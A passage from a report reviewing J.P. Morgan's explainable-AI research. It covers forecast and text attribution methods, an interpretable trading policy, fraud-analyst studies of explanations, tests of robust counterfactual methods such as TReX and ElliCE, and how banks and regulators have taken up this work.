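where φ<sup>t</sup>(s) is its score in the forecast for time *t*. Suppose a model looks back three days, and Tuesday's value gets scores of 5, 4 and 1 in the forecasts for Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. Its total of 10 marks Tuesday as an event if other days have totals near 0. But scores can be negative, so a value that raises one forecast and lowers the next may cancel itself out.

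Villani and colleagues tried this on a neural network that forecasts a household's electricity use, where they could match events to appliances. The totals attributed one surge to the first of the house's submeters and a later surge to the second. These attributions are plausible, but the researchers judged them by looking at graphs. They didn't measure how often the method was right or test it on financial data.

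The same paper introduces Time Consistent SHAP, which treats the whole history of an input as one player. It scores the part of that history from each moment onwards and credits each moment with the difference between successive scores. With five inputs over ten days, this leaves 320 combinations. On the electricity data, its results differed sharply from those of the adapted KernelSHAP, and the two methods often disagreed about which forecasts had the largest scores. The researchers leave open which method is better, so a validator would have little basis for choosing between them.

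Text is also a sequence, and *Progressive Inference* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) makes use of the order in which many language models process it. In a decoder-only model such as GPT-2 or Llama-2, the calculation at each word depends only on that word and the ones before it. If the model classifies texts, analysts can therefore get a provisional classification at every word from a single run.

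The simpler of their two methods scores each word or sentence by how much it changes the provisional answer:

$$\phi_i=p_i-p_{i-1}$$

In an invented example, a model scores how likely a message is to be a complaint. The score starts at 0, drops to −1 after "I like the app", rises to 1 after "The transfer failed" and reaches 1.5 after "Nobody replied". The method credits each sentence with the change in score, so the three get −1, +2 and +0.5. This adds almost no computation, but it considers the sentences in only one order, so a sentence that repeats an earlier point may get little credit.

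The second method hides random parts of the text, runs the model many times and feeds all the provisional answers into KernelSHAP. Each run supplies answers for many combinations of words instead of one. The researchers choose what to hide so that the combinations come close to the mix that Shapley values require.

They tested both methods on seven classification tasks, including film reviews, news and tweets about finance, with 500 texts from each. They hid each text completely, then revealed its words or sentences from the highest score to the lowest and recorded the model's average probability for the correct answer, which a good explanation raises quickly. They then repeated the test from the lowest score to the highest, where a good explanation keeps the probability low. The second method beat all six existing methods on every task in both tests, and the first beat the other methods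 that need little computation on five of the seven tasks.

The gains were uneven. On the finance tweets, the second method averaged 0.847 in the first test, compared with 0.821 for ordinary KernelSHAP, each with a margin of error of about 0.02. The paper reports an improvement of up to 57.5% in the second test, but the drop behind that figure, from 0.337 to 0.214, is 36%.

The tests also hide words in the same way as the method, which may favour it over methods that work differently. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that a text with gaps may not be a sensible input, and that a provisional answer may differ from the one the model would give if the rest of the text were really hidden. Their methods explain the label a model gives to a text, such as "complaint", not the free text a chatbot writes. They did not have human reviewers use the explanations.

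### A trading policy as a decision tree

One published example from the bank in trading is *Risk-Sensitive Compact Decision Trees for Autonomous Execution* (2019). Svitlana Vyetrenko and Shaojie Xu trained a program to carry out large orders and expressed its policy as a decision tree, avoiding post-hoc explanation. Vyetrenko was then in the bank's Quantitative Research team, not AI Research, and Xu was at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

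Selling a large holding all at once pushes the price down, so a trading desk splits the order into smaller ones. It can place each one passively, by naming a price and waiting for a buyer, or aggressively, by accepting the best price buyers are currently offering. Waiting avoids paying the gap between buying and selling prices, but the price may fall before anyone buys.

The program learns by trial and error in a simulated market. At each step, it knows how much it has left to trade and some facts about the market, such as the price gap, the volumes on offer and recent volatility. It then chooses between a passive and an aggressive order. Its reward for each sale is

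$$R_t=(p_t-p_\sigma)\,f_t$$

where *f*<sub>t</sub> is the amount sold, *p*<sub>t</sub> the price, and *p*<sub>σ</sub> the midpoint between the buying and selling prices when the large order arrived. Selling ten units at $49.98 after a midpoint of $50 gives a reward of −$0.20. For purchases, the sign of the price difference is reversed.

To control risk, Vyetrenko and Xu weight good and bad surprises differently. When an outcome differs by *d* from what the program expected, it learns from

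$$U(d)=\begin{cases}(1-\beta)\,d & d>0\\(1+\beta)\,d & d\le 0\end{cases}$$

At β = 0.5, a gain of 10 counts as 5 and a loss of 10 counts as −15. At β = 0, the program always waited, which was cheapest on average but least predictable. At β = 1, it always traded at once, and a trader can choose a value in between.

The result is a table with the best action for every situation. The example has four inputs, divided into two, two, three and four ranges, which makes 48 situations. A standard algorithm turns the table into a tree. In one branch, when a lot is left to trade and the second and third inputs are both high, the program waits if the fourth input is above its top threshold and otherwise trades at once. Because the tree is the policy itself, it shows exactly what the program does, the advantage Rudin claims for readable models. Outsiders learn less from it because the published version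 replaces the names of the inputs and the thresholds with letters.

On historical data for one heavily traded future, the tree cut the cost of trading by 32% compared with an existing strategy, but raised the standard deviation of that cost by 27%. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the desk's tolerance for risk. The result also depends on the simulator's assumptions about how other traders would have reacted to the simulated orders. Vyetrenko and Xu leave a comparison with neural networks to later work, so they don't show how much performance, if any, the desk loses by using a policy it can read.

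### Evidence from fraud review

The bank appears to have published little about explanations for fraud and compliance teams. One example is *Explainable Clustering and Application to Wealth Management Compliance* (Horel, Giesecke and colleagues, 2019), by two researchers at Stanford and two at J.P. Morgan, including J.P. Morgan's Victor Storchan, who later co-wrote the paper on the seven challenges. The 2019 paper doesn't list the J.P. Morgan researchers' team.

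Clustering algorithms group similar cases but don't explain what the cases in each group have in common. Horel and colleagues train a model to predict which group a case belongs to, then apply a statistical test to find the inputs that characterise each group. They describe a real use in wealth management compliance, but their experiments use simulated data and the financial ratios of US companies.

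Better evidence on fraud comes from outside the bank. Amarasinghe and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and the fraud-detection company Feedzai, asked three professional analysts to review real transactions from a large online retailer. The retailer's model automatically approves most transactions and rejects the riskiest, so the analysts mainly see the uncertain ones. They could approve a transaction, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

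The analysts reviewed 500 transactions under each of seven conditions. They saw the transaction data alone, the data with the model's risk score, or the data and score with one of five explanations. Three of these explanations came from SHAP, LIME and a similar method called TreeInterpreter. The other two were controls, one listing random inputs and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on the transaction's timestamp.

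| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost to wrong decisions | Average time (seconds) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% |
| With irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% |

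The risk score made the analysts faster and more often correct. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or revenue, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts significantly. Real explanations did no better than random ones. But explanations did make the analysts more confident. The analysts were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people whether they find explanations helpful.

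In an earlier experiment with the same analysts and retailer, Jesus and colleagues found that explanations improved accuracy. But half of the transactions in that experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15% of those the analysts review in practice, and the researchers counted every mistake equally, regardless of the money involved.

A study of three analysts at one retailer can't establish whether explanations would help at banks, and it could have missed a modest benefit. SHAP was also the first explanation the analysts saw, which may be why it slowed them more than the random inputs they saw later. But they had already practised with the score alone, so inexperience with the task is unlikely to explain why they slowed down once explanations appeared. A bank that wants to add SHAP scores to its analysts' screens could run the same comparison first, with random explanations as a control.

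## How have researchers, banks and regulators received the work?

Outside researchers have engaged most with the group's methods for producing counterfactual explanations that remain valid after a model is retrained. They have rerun one of those methods, with mixed results, and have cited several of the group's other papers without testing them.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, gives a rough idea of how widely people cite the bank's AI research. ETO's *J.P. Morgan* profile lists 193 AI articles that the bank's researchers released between 2014 and 2024, with an average of 14.1 citations each. Seventeen were highly cited. Among the companies ETO tracks, the bank ranked 67th for the number of articles but only 250th for citations per article. These figures cover all the bank's AI research, including work from before the group existed, and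 the profile does not list explainability separately. The 21 articles that ETO classes as AI safety, which may include some of the work on explanation, averaged 33.6 citations.

### Tests of the retraining methods

*Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) surveys 35 methods for making counterfactuals more dependable, 18 of which deal with changes to the model. Only eight of those 18 offer a guarantee. Four of the eight guarantees are probabilistic, including those for RobX and its successor for neural networks, both by Hamman and colleagues. The survey's classification of these two methods is a little generous, because both guarantees have gaps.

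The survey describes the methods without rerunning them, but it offers some support for RobX over the simpler fix of aiming for a higher output. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Black and others showing that, for complex models, a high output at the counterfactual itself may not be enough, and RobX also checks the points around it.

J.P. Morgan partly funded three of the survey's four authors, Junqi Jiang, Antonio Rago and Francesca Toni. It also co-sponsors Toni's research chair at Imperial College London with the Royal Academy of Engineering. The survey is therefore not fully independent of the bank, but it shows no obvious favouritism. It lists two competing methods by its own authors as having deterministic guarantees, which are stronger than RobX's.

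They also found that most studies compared a new method with at most two robust alternatives, and that none had run experiments with users. So none had asked applicants whether they would accept advice that was harder to follow but more likely to stay valid.

Two comparisons from 2026 rerun RobX's successor, which other researchers call TReX or T:Rex, but neither reruns RobX itself. TReX is unrelated to T-CREx, the group's method for producing rules.

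Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, start from the fact that many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. A lender that retrains could end up with any of them. Their method looks for the nearest counterfactual that even the least favourable of these models would approve. It approximates the set of good models with an ellipsoid around the current model's weights, which reduces the requirement to one condition:

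$$\hat\theta^{\top}x-\sqrt{2\varepsilon\,x^{\top}H^{-1}x}\;\ge\;t$$

In this formula, *x* is the counterfactual, θ̂ the current weights and *t* the output needed for approval. The tolerance ε is how much worse another model may fit the data than the current one, and *H* measures how fast the fit worsens as the weights change. In an invented example, the current model gives a counterfactual an output of 1.2, approval requires at least 0, and the square root is 0.9. The least favourable model then gives 0.3, so the advice holds. With a tolerance four times as large, the square root doubles to 1.8 and the advice fails. For neural networks, the calculation covers only the weights in the last layer.

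The researchers tested the advice against three collections of alternative networks. They made one by retraining the network from different random starting points, one by adding random noise to its weights, and one by making small adversarial changes to those weights. A counterfactual passed only if every network in the collection approved it. The table shows the results on the HELOC home-equity data, which they call FICO, and on German Credit.

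| Data and test | Passed: ElliCE | Passed: TReX | Distance: ElliCE | Distance: TReX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, retraining | 100% | 83% | 3.53 | 3.12 |
| HELOC, random noise | 100% | 1% | 4.91 | 3.07 |
| HELOC, adversarial changes | 100% | 0% | 5.06 | 2.77 |
| German Credit, retraining | 100% | 99% | 3.48 | 3.47 |
| German Credit, random noise | 100% | 97% | 4.32 | 4.03 |
| German Credit, adversarial changes | 100% | 99% | 4.00 | 4.23 |

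The retraining test is the fairest one for TReX, whose guarantee concerns ordinary model changes. Hamman and colleagues never promised protection against changes designed to defeat the advice, so the adversarial results don't contradict their theory. Still, TReX lost on HELOC after ordinary retraining, and it failed almost completely under random noise.

The settings may explain part of the gap. Turbal and colleagues tuned each method to pass as many tests as possible, but TReX's counterfactuals on HELOC moved closer to the applicant as the tests got harder. A stricter threshold would normally push them further away, so the tuning may not have found a suitable one. On German Credit, where the two methods suggested changes of similar size, they were about equally reliable. ElliCE was roughly four times as fast on both datasets.

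In *Recourse Bench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) compare 27 methods without promoting a new one. They first tried to reproduce each method's published results. For TReX, 16 of 24 figures came within 15% of the originals, and the researchers rated its main empirical claim "partially verified". The share of counterfactuals that survived the removal of one training case matched especially closely, with a difference of less than 1% in one HELOC test. Scores for the counterfactuals' realism matched least well.

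They then generated counterfactuals for a model trained on German Credit and checked them on a model trained on South German Credit, a corrected version of that dataset. With neural networks, 70% of TReX's counterfactuals remained valid. Of the six other methods, LARR reached 100%, RBR 76% and CVAS 70%, and the rest did worse. The benchmark samples at most 50 cases, so the gap between TReX and RBR could be three people. LARR's lead is much larger, but on a dataset about reoffending it found no valid counterfactuals for a neural network, while TReX found them for 96% of cases.

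The number of changes a counterfactual requires matters more to applicants. On credit-default data, TReX's counterfactuals for a neural network changed an average of 14.6 of the 20 inputs, compared with 6.2 for ProPlace, another method designed to survive retraining. Some inputs are only different categories of the same fact, but advice to change most of an application is hard to follow even if it stays valid after retraining. Ahmed and colleagues mostly used each method's published settings, so a lender might get better results by tuning them.

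### Citations without a test

*Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) cites GLOBE-CE as one way to summarise what people could change to get a better decision. The paper focuses on people who can't change the decision at all because the inputs that count against them are fixed. GLOBE-CE doesn't identify these people, because it can fail to find a change that would reverse a refusal even when one exists.

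Their tool, ReVer, searches for whole groups with no such route. They applied it to the public formula that Pennsylvania uses to assess the risk of reoffending, and treated age and gender as fixed but criminal history as changeable. It found two groups that the formula can never rate as low-risk. They give men aged 21 to 25 as an example. Earlier methods check individual cases and can miss such people. In tests on other data, those methods wrongly cleared between 2.8% and 37.4% of the groups they examined.

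A lender could use ReVer to look for applicants who have no recourse before it deploys a model. But ReVer works only for linear models, and Lawless and colleagues expect tree ensembles to need new algorithms. Much of the group's work on recourse concerns tree ensembles, so ReVer can't yet fill the gap that GLOBE-CE leaves there.

The group's work on forecasts has had a similar reception. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) cites Time Consistent SHAP and the exact scores that Villani and colleagues derived for standard forecasting models, but includes neither in its comparisons. For linear forecasters, it checks its own estimates against the same kind of formula that Villani and colleagues used, and the two matched on three real datasets.

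Zhao and colleagues also tested TempShap on artificial data in which one input mattered around step 9 of a 24-step window and another around step 17. TempShap placed them at 9.4 and 16.4, while a rival method that groups inputs together placed them at 13.0 and 11.5. A test like this would have helped Villani's team by showing which of their two methods comes closer to a known answer.

### A fraud study on the bank's simulated payments

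Researchers can rarely get real payment records, so J.P. Morgan's simulated records are useful to outsiders. *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (Dao, 2023), an undergraduate dissertation at the National University of Singapore, used them to test explanations of fraud alerts. The explanation methods came from outside the J.P. Morgan group, so the study shows interest in the bank's data but doesn't test the group's methods.

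The dataset has about 1.5 million transactions, of which 2% are fraudulent. Dao linked each transaction to the accounts, customers and countries involved, and trained a neural network on the resulting graph. The network's AUC was 0.964, but it was only 0.892 without two inputs Dao had added: the change in amount and the time between a customer's transactions. The network classified 94.6% of transactions correctly, but this figure means little because approving every transaction in the full dataset would be right 98% of the time.

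Each explanation combines a diagram of the most important connections, Shapley values for the transaction's inputs, and similar scores that estimate the effect of removing a connection. In one case, a customer made several quick payments to accounts in places such as Gabon and the Northern Mariana Islands, followed by a withdrawal. The network flagged the withdrawal, and the connection to that customer contributed most to the alert. Dao considers this consistent with account takeover, in which a criminal gains control of someone else's account and quickly moves the money out.

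The explanation is plausible, but the only evidence for it is four worked cases, and it was not tested with fraud analysts. Plausibility is a weak standard, because the analysts in the study by Amarasinghe and colleagues did no better with real explanations than with random ones. Dao also acknowledges that the three parts may contradict each other and leaves the analyst to resolve any contradictions.

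Fraud in the simulated data is simpler and more regular than real fraud, and a real criminal might slow down to avoid attention. J.P. Morgan doesn't disclose the exact rules its simulated criminals follow, so Dao had to look for the patterns in the data. If the bank published the rules, researchers could check whether an explanation identifies what made a transaction fraudulent, which is one of the main advantages of a simulation.

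### Use by banks and regulators

The group's credit experiments use public datasets such as HELOC and German Credit, so they don't show whether the bank uses the group's methods in live lending decisions. The bank's Explainable AI Center of Excellence could bring the methods into the business, but a lending team with access to them might not base decisions on them. Horel and colleagues describe a real use of their method, but in wealth management compliance, not lending.

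The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance discusses interpretability only briefly, and too generally to count as a response to the group's work. A bank that wanted to rely on RobX or T-CREx would still have to convince its own validators that the method suits the purpose.

*A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (Yeo, van der Heever and colleagues, 2023), which covers 69 papers, cites Chen and Storchan's *Seven challenges* and, like it, advises matching the explanation to the audience. It also suggests that supervisors might find information missing. In a preliminary study it describes, supervisors considered every type of information about an AI system relevant, while banks considered only some types relevant. Yeo and colleagues write that such differences often delay the approval of financial services.

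Yeo and colleagues write that applicants mainly want the reasons for their own result, whereas regulators want to know how the whole model works and how the company built it. RobX and Counterfactual SHAP are designed for applicants. GLOBE-CE and T-CREx come closer to what regulators need because they describe how a model treats whole groups, but they don't document how it was trained or who is responsible for it. Yeo and colleagues also recommend starting with a transparent model and moving to a more complex one only if the transparent model doesn't perform well enough, which is close to Rudin's position.

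Researchers at Barclays proposed in 2026 to examine the internal workings of language models used in finance. J.P. Morgan's closest published work, the text method by Kariyappa and colleagues, scores the words and sentences in a model's input. These scores can show that a sentence influenced a label, but not how the model processed it. The Barclays approach could matter more as banks use language models to write text as well as classify it.
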